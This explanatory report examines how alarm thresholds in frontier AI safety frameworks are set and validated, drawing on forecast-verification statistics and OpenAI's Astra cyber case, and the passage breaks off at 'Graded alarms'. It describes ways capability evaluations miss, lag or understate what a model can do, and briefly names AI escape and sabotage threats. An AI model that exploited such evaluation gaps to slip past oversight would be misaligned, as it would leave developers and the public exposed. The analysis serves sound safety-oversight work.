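# Validating early-warning indicators as thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

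## What is an early-warning threshold in an AI safety framework?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will apply once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of building and releasing the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google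 belong.

The frameworks cover a narrow range of very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The usual concerns are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research faster than people can manage.

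### The if-then rule

Each framework is built around a conditional rule that if a model has a stated ability, the developer applies stated safeguards. For example, OpenAI requires strong security for a model that can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It also requires strong protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. Security mostly means guarding the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run with every protection removed. Protections against misuse include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and restricting who gets access.

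An if-then rule suits a danger that has not yet appeared. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components fail. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that their estimates rely heavily on expert judgement. The Forum argues for if-then rules because a concrete trigger guards against applying safeguards too early or too late. The trigger only works if the developer can tell when its condition has been met or is about to be.

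### Outcome, capability threshold and alarm level

Discussions of these rules often run together three different things, which an example from cybersecurity can keep apart.

People fear that criminals or hostile states will use a model to break into well-defended systems they could not breach before. The outcome is this real gain in attackers' ability, generally called uplift when measured against what people can do without the AI system. Researchers cannot observe this outcome directly in a laboratory test, because it depends on who gets hold of the model, what they attempt and how well defenders respond.

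The capability threshold describes what the model can do. OpenAI sets two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a broad instruction. This is closer to being testable, but it is still hard to test because the definition gives no number for "many", and a thorough check would take teams of experts and a long list of real systems.

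So the developer turns to something cheaper, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks that a computer can mark. Suppose the set has 100 tasks, and experts judge that a model at the Critical level would solve about 80. The developer agrees to act at 60. The score is the indicator and 60 is the alarm level. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

The three can occur in any combination. A model might score 65 because similar tasks appeared in its training data, yet fall well short of the threshold. Another might already be over the threshold but score 55 because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. A third might be far past the threshold but give attackers no help because the safeguards hold. That last case makes the alarm harder to check later, because outside observers can't distinguish harm that was prevented from harm that would never have happened.

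On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, based on early tests and expert opinion. Although it had no firm finding at that point, it tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

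OpenAI published the firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it then broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

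The alarm therefore came 25 days before the formal finding, but the model already existed on 7 August and could quite possibly do then what the experts confirmed later. That timing is good enough for protections at release. It is less satisfactory for protections during development, which OpenAI also requires at the Critical level. All of this evidence concerns what the model can do, so it doesn't measure whether attackers have gained anything.

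### How the three main frameworks differ

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) share the broad purpose of OpenAI's framework, but the three companies handle the alarm level quite differently.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | High and Critical | A table of capability or usage thresholds |
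| Alarm level | "Alert threshold", slightly before a critical level | "Indicative threshold" on automated tests | No test score fixed in advance |
| Next step | Closer analysis and a response plan | Review by an internal safety group, which can order deeper testing | A reasoned case in a published Risk Report |

Google DeepMind's version comes nearest to an early warning in the ordinary sense. Its "early warning evaluations" test for specific dangerous abilities and estimate how close a model is to a critical level. The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Because a model could reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments, DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below it. Crossing the alert threshold is a sign that a model may reach the critical level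 before the next assessment. The distance between the two is the "safety buffer". If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model crosses it. It first analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which will usually mean applying safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a developer under commercial pressure could reset an inconvenient threshold in the same way. DeepMind publishes neither numerical alert thresholds nor a rule for distinguishing the two cases.

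The Tracked Capability Levels, which DeepMind added in April 2026, are capability thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Although they sit lower, they are not alarm levels, and they have their own proportionate safeguards.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds are scores, set in advance, at which a model may already have reached a capability threshold, whereas DeepMind's alert is for a model that may reach one soon. An indicative threshold therefore has no buffer built into its definition. OpenAI gets its margin by starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, and by having its internal Safety Advisory Group weigh all the available evidence. When reviewing results, the group can also ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

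OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that sets out how the company meets its legal duties, describes a further margin. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The document explains that this happens because some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it is above. For example, a model that cannot attack known flaws is unlikely to be able to find and attack unknown ones, but a model that can attack known flaws may still be unable to do so. Such a test will miss few dangerous models but will flag some safe ones.

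Version 2 appears to remain OpenAI's latest published text. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework because progress on its forthcoming models called for a broader approach.

Anthropic has moved away from preset tests. It still lists capability thresholds, covering chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research. But it writes that it cannot at present give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed them. Instead, it relies on Risk Reports, in which it uses evidence about abilities, threats and safeguards to argue for an overall judgement. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations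 if other developers do not, arguing that a careful developer that paused while others raced ahead could leave the world less safe.

An argued report has the advantage that it can include evidence no one foresaw, whereas a fixed score can go out of date within months. But with an argued report, an outsider cannot say beforehand which result would count as an alarm, and so cannot check afterwards whether the developer acted when it should have. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem in at least one area. Alongside its threshold for automated research, it says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, tied to less demanding safeguards, may be worth adding.

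The companies also word their thresholds differently, which affects how hard the thresholds are to monitor. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, while DeepMind's equivalent refers to enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on how people use the model. A task score is at least the right kind of evidence for OpenAI's threshold. Judging whether a model meets DeepMind's threshold also requires estimating how attackers would use the ability and how much damage would follow.

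### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement expected to change before an outcome begins, and a lagging indicator changes only afterward. OpenAI uses both terms to define its Critical threshold for "AI self-improvement", the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is that improvements equivalent to a new model generation take a fifth as long as they did in 2024, for instance four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months.

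The lagging version is more convincing because it measures the acceleration itself, but it comes very late. If "several months" means three, roughly three generations of models, each more capable than the last, will have gone by before the measurement is complete. DeepMind has a similar threshold, which a model reaches once it *has been used* to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also depend on a measured doubling in the pace of progress. The leading version would come sooner, but it assumes that a superhuman research agent produces faster progress. Shortages of computing power or slow experiments could prevent this.

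Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which outcome it is compared with. Astra's scores came before any harm that attackers might do with the model after release, but after the training that gave the model its ability.

Developers want a leading indicator partly because they test at intervals. In the invented example, a model that scores 58 does not trigger the alarm, which is set at 60. If scores typically rise by 25 points between rounds of testing, the next model will score 83, which is above the level that experts associate with the capability threshold, and the alarm will not have gone off before then.

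Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI needed several weeks to prepare Astra for release, even though it was adding to protections it had strengthened with each launch since February. Larger projects take longer, and OpenAI gives this as the reason for its High level in self-improvement. It says major investments in safety research and security must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it needs an earlier milestone by which to have made real progress on them. High is therefore an early warning for Critical as well as a threshold in its own right.

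Tests may also understate what a model can do. Users may find better ways of prompting it or connect it to better tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. An alarm level set exactly at the capability threshold would leave no room for that error.

### What it means to validate an alarm level

OpenAI uses "validating" for one step, in which deep dives provide further evidence on whether the automated tests' results on a capability threshold were correct. An early-warning threshold that triggers expensive safeguards needs broader evidence. The developer should have evidence that the indicator measures what it is meant to measure, that it changes before the outcome does, and that acting at the chosen threshold is better than not acting.

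The perfect ExploitBench score illustrates the problem of measurement, because on its own it could have reflected either skill or prior exposure. OpenAI had to write new tasks to find out which. Timing requires different evidence. Even an excellent test of hacking skill gives no early warning if attackers benefit from a model before its score reaches the threshold, or so soon afterwards that nobody has time to respond. Checking this requires tracking both scores and real-world outcomes across a series of models, and developers mostly lack the data on outcomes.

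Whether action is worthwhile depends on the disruption it causes as well as the alarm's accuracy. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If the developer in the example lowered its alarm level from 60 to 20, it would almost never miss a dangerous model. But it would also apply such safeguards to nearly every model it made, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

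## How are false alarms and misses counted?

Counting the misses and false alarms that an alarm level produces requires comparing a record of alarms with a record of outcomes. Weather forecasters have done this since the 1880s, and most of the methods come from them and from medical researchers.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a researcher divides the past into 200 periods and notes for each one whether the alarm sounded and whether the outcome followed. (The numbers are again invented, and no AI developer has a record that long.) Each period falls into one of four cells.

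| | Outcome followed | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 hits | 19 false alarms | 27 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 171 correct silences | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (hits + misses) / all periods | 10/200 = 5% |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 8/10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | misses / (hits + misses) | 2/10 = 20% |
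| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) | 19/190 = 10% |
| False-alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 19/27 = 70% |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 8/27 = 30% |

A forecaster can raise the hit rate just by issuing more warnings. The forecast-checking guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, therefore advises reading the hit rate together with the false-alarm ratio.

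The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. In the example, the rate divides the 19 false alarms by the number of quiet periods, while the ratio divides them by the number of alarms. Barnes and colleagues (2009), in *Corrigendum: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, found that 10 of 26 meteorological articles used the terms inconsistently with their accepted definitions. An American forecasting page, *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), calls the ratio the "False Alarm Rate" and uses "Hit Rate" for the share of all forecasts that were correct. By its definitions, the example would have a hit rate of 89.5% instead of 80%, and a false-alarm rate of 70% instead of 10%.

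The share of correct forecasts, usually called accuracy, is a poor measure when outcomes are rare. The rule in the example is right in 179 of 200 periods, but an alarm that never sounded would be right in 190. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, trace this objection to critics of a tornado forecaster in 1884. They recommend comparing forecasts with chance. If the 27 alarms were placed at random over the 200 periods, about 1.35 of them would coincide with an outcome, so the rule's 8 hits are roughly six times the number expected by chance.

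Ebert and Milne argue that only one existing score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is adequate for rare and severe events. In the example, this score is 70 percentage points. According to CAWCR, the score is better suited to common events, because for rare ones it depends too heavily on the hit rate. Publishing all four cells avoids this dispute because readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

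### Why most alarms can be false

The rule in the example sounds before most outcomes and stays silent in most quiet periods, yet 70% of its alarms are false. This is because quiet periods outnumber outcomes by 19 to 1. A small share of a large group (10% of 190) comes to more than a large share of a small one (80% of 10). In general:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

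If the hit rate stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the share of alarms that are false depends on how often outcomes occur. It is 11% when outcomes occur in half of all periods and about 93% when they occur in one period in a hundred. At the example's base rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the alarms to be true.

Hospitals face the same problem with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, checked one widely used system against 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The system flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis (the hit rate) and about 12% of those without it (the false-alarm rate). Only 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, or about six false alerts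 for every true one. Doctors did not see the alerts, so the alerts could not affect the outcomes being counted. When an alarm triggers safeguards, they may prevent the outcome it warned of, and a correct alarm would then be counted as false.

An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the example, the chance of an outcome rises from 5% to 30% when the alarm sounds and drops to about 1% when it doesn't. Whether 30% justifies action depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do. AI thresholds are harder to assess because nobody knows the base rate. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, 30% of alarms are correct if the base rate is 5%, but only 7% are if it is 1%.

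The counts also depend on what the researcher treats as one case. Suppose she cuts each of the 200 periods into four, and each false alarm falls in just one of the shorter periods. There are now 790 quiet periods. The false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 2.4%, although the alarm sounded just as often, while the false-alarm ratio stays at 70%.

The sepsis results changed even more when Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour rather than once per hospital stay. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that counting by stay overstates the system's performance, partly because it discards false alerts that patients with sepsis set off long before they became ill. Hourly counting has its own arbitrary choices, such as how far ahead to look. Similarly, if one model exceeds the alarm level in five successive tests, a developer could count one alarm or five. It should decide which before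 looking at the results.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each alarm level has its own two-by-two table. If the alarm level in the example is a score of 60, raising or lowering it might give these results:

| Alarm level | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 190) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 76 | 100% | 40% | 88% |
| 60 | 8 | 19 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
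| 70 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 2% | 44% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible alarm level. A useless indicator produces a diagonal line, because its alarms are as common in quiet periods as before outcomes. A better one produces a curve that bends towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

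The area under the curve sums this up in one number, which is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher reading than a randomly chosen case without it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Straight lines through the three points above give an area of about 0.93.

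That area is very good, but it is the same for all three rows of the table, including the one where half the outcomes are missed and the one where 88% of alarms are false, because it depends only on how the readings rank the cases. If a new version of the test halved every score, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but an alarm still set at 60 would rarely sound.

Real warning systems show the same gap. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model that uses linked birth and death records to predict deaths. The area under the curve was 0.85, but at the chosen alarm level the hit rate was 50% and about 80% of alarms were false. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, the hit rate of a standard score fell from 72% to 42% when the researchers moved the alarm level to raise precision from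 5% to 10%. A larger area also doesn't guarantee a better alarm. In *Prehospital early warning scores for adults with suspected sepsis*, one score had a larger area than another in some groups of patients but similar accuracy at the alarm levels that ambulance crews could use.

Statisticians disagree about whether this makes the area misleading. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, think ROC plots can mislead readers when outcomes are rare, and they prefer to plot precision against the hit rate. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the area is a correct measure of something narrower, how well the readings separate the two groups, and that the precision-recall plot leaves out correct silences. They also write that no area is high enough to label a model "useful". On either view, a developer that reports a good area still has to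 show the table for the alarm level it intends to use.

### How little a few outcomes prove

The 80% hit rate rests on only ten outcomes. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence at that size. Suppose the alarm had sounded before all ten, and call the true miss rate *m*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself ten times. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find how common a side effect could be when no patient in a small trial has had it. They look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

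(1 − *m*)^10 = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a rule that misses about a quarter of all outcomes, which is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. After three outcomes without a miss, the bound is 63%. It takes 29 outcomes without a miss to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. For the two misses in the original example, the same exact method gives an upper bound of about 51%.

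The error bars usually reported with AI test results can hide this uncertainty. They rely on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. For a perfect score, the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the true miss rate were known to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail badly in small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The false-alarm rate is less uncertain because the example has 190 quiet periods. A Wilson interval puts it between about 6.5% and 15%.

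All these bounds assume that cases are independent, but successive AI models are not, because they often share training data, design and testers. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer or with the same architecture are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Models from rival companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

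These studies measured models' mistakes rather than alarm failures, but a quirk that makes a test understate one model's ability will probably have the same effect on closely related models. Counting five related releases separately can therefore count a single success or failure five times.

*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* describes a rough correction that medical statisticians use for this. It amounts to dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Suppose the ten outcomes came from two model families, five from each, and *ρ* is 0.5, which is a guess. The divisor is 3, so the ten count as about 3.3 independent outcomes, and the upper bound after a perfect record rises from 26% to 59%. If *ρ* is 1, each family counts as a single case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)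 also notes for groups of related test questions, and the bound rises to 78%.

### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm that sounds the day before the outcome counts as a hit in the table, but it comes too late for a developer whose safeguards take six weeks to build. The definition of a hit should therefore include a minimum lead time. If three of the eight hits in the example came less than six weeks ahead, the useful hit rate is 50%. For planning purposes, those three count as misses, but they are not false alarms, since the outcome did follow.

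There should also be a maximum time between an alarm and the outcome it predicts. Without one, an alarm could be counted as correct however much later the outcome occurred, so no alarm would ever count as false.

Among patients whose sepsis the software flagged in time, Tuttle and colleagues found a median lead time of two hours, and a quarter had 45 minutes or less. OpenAI's warning about Astra came 25 days before its formal finding. Measured against that finding, the warning would count as a hit if safeguards took three weeks to put in place, but as a miss if they took five. Lead time can also be negative, meaning that the warning comes after the threshold has been crossed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the delay between when an AI system crosses a danger threshold and when testers detect it, and suggests that the delay may be long if testing is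 limited.

### Testing a rule on cases that did not shape it

If a researcher picks the alarm level that best fits ten past outcomes, the hit rate for those ten will overstate how well the indicator predicts new ones. The problem gets worse as she tries more indicators. With three past outcomes, an indicator that sounds at random half the time has a one-in-eight chance of sounding before all three. If she tries 24 such indicators, she should expect about three to have perfect hit rates by chance.

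An alarm rule should be chosen on one set of cases and tested on another, normally a later one, because the alarm has to work on future cases. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts about network intrusions, set its threshold on data up to 15 January 2025 and tested it unchanged on the following two and a half weeks. It also removed cases whose time windows overlapped both sets.

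A hindcast, or test on past cases, is fair only if it excludes information that people didn't have at the time. In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) measured how much breaking this rule can affect results. They used 32,593 student records from Open University courses to predict who would fail or withdraw. With only the information available on day 7, the best area under the ROC curve was 0.715. When they deliberately gave the same method later information, the area rose to 0.967, mostly because of later coursework and marks. Even on day 56, predictions made without later information reached only 0.860.

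Lê and colleagues therefore cut off every data source at the chosen date before combining any of them, and stop the analysis if a later record gets through. The equivalent for an AI developer is to use the scores older models had when they came out, not scores from later retests with better prompts and tools.

The past cases must also include periods without a disaster, because a study of disasters alone can yield a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. Even the apparent hits may be spurious. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations in constant conditions and selected 266 runs in which the population collapsed by chance. Two popular warning signs, growing fluctuations and a growing resemblance between successive readings, were more common before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. Ecologists take such signs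 as evidence that conditions are deteriorating, but here the chance decline towards collapse produced them.

Most hindcasts of AI progress predict test scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted six forecasting methods to the first group and tested them on the second, then fitted them to the first two and tested them on the third, and so on. For the leading models, the typical error ranged from about 8 percentage points for the best method to 20 for the worst. Because they also used these results to choose among the methods, the best method's error would probably be somewhat larger on new models. They also published forecasts for January 2026, nearly a year ahead, including scores of 55% to 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Forecasts like these are a stronger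 test because nobody could have fitted them to the results, but they still predict the indicator rather than the harm it is meant to warn of.

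## Where should the alarm level be set?

Setting an alarm level means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Weather forecasters have used a simple rule for this since the 1960s, but it assumes that a precaution takes effect immediately. An AI developer also needs a margin for the progress that models make while the developer tests them and builds safeguards.

### The cost-loss rule

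Suppose a precaution costs *C*, whether or not the outcome follows. If the outcome comes and nobody has taken the precaution, the loss is *L*. When the probability of the outcome is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average and acting costs *C*, so acting is cheaper if *pL* is greater than *C*:

act when *p* > *C*/*L*

A farmer who can spend $100 to protect a $1,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If she acts on 100 nights when the chance is 15%, about 85 of her alarms will be false, but she will spend $10,000 to avoid losing about $15,000.

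Few precautions work perfectly. If one prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, acting costs *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*, and the rule becomes:

act when *p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If the farmer's covers save half the crop, she should wait until frost is 20% likely before using them. Likewise, weak safeguards are worth their cost only when the danger is more likely, so a developer can't set the alarm level without also testing its safeguards.

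The same reasoning can rank the alarm levels in the last section's example, which had 200 periods and 10 outcomes. CAWCR adds up a warning rule's expenses by charging *C* for every alarm, true or false, and *L* for every miss. If *C* is 1 and the precaution works fully, the totals are:

| Alarm level | Alarms | Misses | Total if *L* = 3 | Total if *L* = 10 | Total if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
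| 50 | 86 | 0 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 60 | 27 | 2 | 33 | 47 | 227 |
| 70 | 9 | 5 | 24 | 59 | 509 |
| Never act | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Always act | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The best alarm level falls from 70 to 60 to 50 as the loss from a miss grows. When a miss causes 100 times as much loss as a precaution, the best level is one at which 88% of alarms are false, because the 76 false alarms together cause less loss than a single miss.

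A rare outcome makes this harder to achieve. As Stephenson showed in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (2025), warnings cost less on average than never acting only if

hit rate / false-alarm rate > [*C*/(*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − base rate)/base rate]

If *L* is ten times *C* and the base rate is 5%, an alarm is worth having only if its hit rate is at least 2.1 times its false-alarm rate. The alarm at 60 easily meets this requirement, with a hit rate eight times its false-alarm rate. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the hit rate would have to be 111 times the false-alarm rate. The alarm at 60 would then be worth having only if *L* were more than about 126 times *C*.

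Aiming for the lowest average losses may also be wrong if one very large loss would be ruinous. In an example with a base rate of one in 30 and a loss ten times the cost, Stephenson found that average losses were lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at 23%. On the curve he assumed, moving from 8% to 23% raises the hit rate from just under a half to about three quarters. This supports setting a lower alarm level for catastrophic harms than the basic rule gives.

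Human reactions to false alarms, however, favour a higher alarm level. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the cost-loss model so that people comply less when more warnings turn out to be false, and found that it can then be better to warn only at a probability above *C*/*L*. In the table's last case, if staff obey every alarm when the level is 60, a level of 50 stops being the better choice once they ignore more than about 15% of its alarms. A developer can prevent some of this non-compliance by making the response compulsory.

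### When nobody agrees on the cost or the loss

For AI, both the cost and the loss are disputed. The cost includes the work that safeguards block, some of which is defensive, and the loss would come from an event that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum treats how to weigh benefits against harms as a question for public debate as well as for technical experts.

However, the rule requires only the ratio of the loss to the cost, and a rough estimate is often enough. In the table, 60 is the best of the three levels when the loss is between 6 and about 30 times the cost, and 50 is the best for any larger loss. Someone who puts the loss at 50 times the cost and someone who puts it at 5,000 times can therefore agree on a level of 50.

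CAWCR describes a more general check: plotting a rule's relative value (the share of the possible saving that it achieves) against the ratio of cost to loss (*C*/*L*). The value peaks where *C*/*L* equals the base rate. The peak value is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 70% for the alarm at 60. That alarm has value only when the loss is between about 3.4 and about 87 times the cost. Below that range, never acting is better, and above it, always acting is better. A developer could publish the range and let readers apply their own estimates.

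Two problems remain. First, if the loss is a million times the cost, the rule requires action at a probability of one in a million, and no feasible set of tests could show that the probability is lower than that. In practice, the safeguards would always be on and the alarm would have no purpose. Second, the developer pays most of the cost while the public would bear most of the loss, so a company that counted only its own losses would set its alarm level too high.

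### A margin for growing capability

The cost-loss rule doesn't allow for delay. Suppose an indicator doubles every *D* months, tests are *T* months apart and safeguards take *R* months to put in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level, so nobody finds out that its successors have passed it until the next test, *T* months later. The safeguards are ready *R* months after that. By then the indicator has grown by a factor of 2^((*T*+*R*)/*D*), and it must still be no higher than the danger level, the reading that corresponds to the capability threshold. So:

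alarm level = danger level × 2^(−(*T*+*R*)/*D*)

| Doubling time (*D*) | Test interval (*T*) | Time for safeguards (*R*) | Alarm level, as share of danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 25% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | 50% |

If the indicator is the length of task a model can complete, and the danger level is 40 hours, the alarm should be set at about 14 hours in the first row and at 5 hours in the second. A developer that keeps the 14-hour alarm after growth has sped up will have its safeguards ready up to three months late. One that uses the 5-hour alarm while growth is still slow will have them ready six to nine months early. The cost-loss rule can help a developer decide which mistake is worse.

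A percentage score can't keep doubling, so the margin is better expressed in points for a test with a maximum score. In the first section's invented example, the capability threshold was 80, the alarm was set at 60, and scores rose by 25 points between tests. The alarm would have to drop to 55 to allow for the testing interval alone, and to 30 if the safeguards took another interval of the same length to put in place.

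The alarm level should also allow for measurement error. If a test may understate a model's ability by a factor of *k*, the developer should divide the alarm level by *k*. When *k* is 1.5, the 35% in the first row becomes 24%. An error in the doubling time matters more, since changing it from four months to two cuts the alarm level almost threefold. Using the fastest growth that seems plausible is therefore safer than using the recent average.

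A developer can't work out where to set the alarm level without a figure for the testing interval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company explained neither its safety buffer nor what determines how often it tests. The assessment also criticized DeepMind for repeating its tests when it notices a jump in ability, because by then the jump may be too large to prepare for. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, DeepMind checks for such jumps after completed rounds of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. This should catch jumps sooner, but the framework still gives no maximum interval.

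### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic once published a numerical margin. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, it aimed to set its alarms a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level, so that training could continue safely during the tests. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

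In a later version of the policy, Anthropic estimated that progress from 2018 to 2024 had been equivalent to about a 35-fold increase each year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months and a fourfold one a little under five, which leaves roughly six weeks for testing. Since large safeguards take longer than that, the policy required a pause in training if they weren't ready. A pause stops the model from improving, so the developer can leave *R* out of the formula.

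If an alarm sounded, Anthropic would also examine whether it had been too cautious. If the model was more than a sixfold increase away from danger, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to revise the policy with its board's approval before resuming training.

For autonomous abilities, Anthropic set the alarm at passing half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. It described this as a conservative choice that would provide the buffer. The weakness was that Anthropic had no method for showing that a model passing half the tasks was still a sixfold increase in compute short of the dangerous ability.

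In its October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic dropped the figure from the new policy, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. It asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. It also lengthened the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

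That second change used up some of the margin. Anthropic roughly estimated that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Multiplied by a fourfold increase in effective compute, this raised the most progress that could go untested from about 5.3-fold to 6.9-fold, which is more than the old buffer. Better tests may have justified the smaller margin, but nobody had to show that they did, because the required margin was no longer stated.

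### Graded alarms

A single alarm level commits the developer to the whole response at once. It can instead spread the response over several levels, and start the cheap steps early. Take the first row of the margin table, and suppose that two of the three months needed for safeguards go on building them and one on switching them on. The developer could use these levels:

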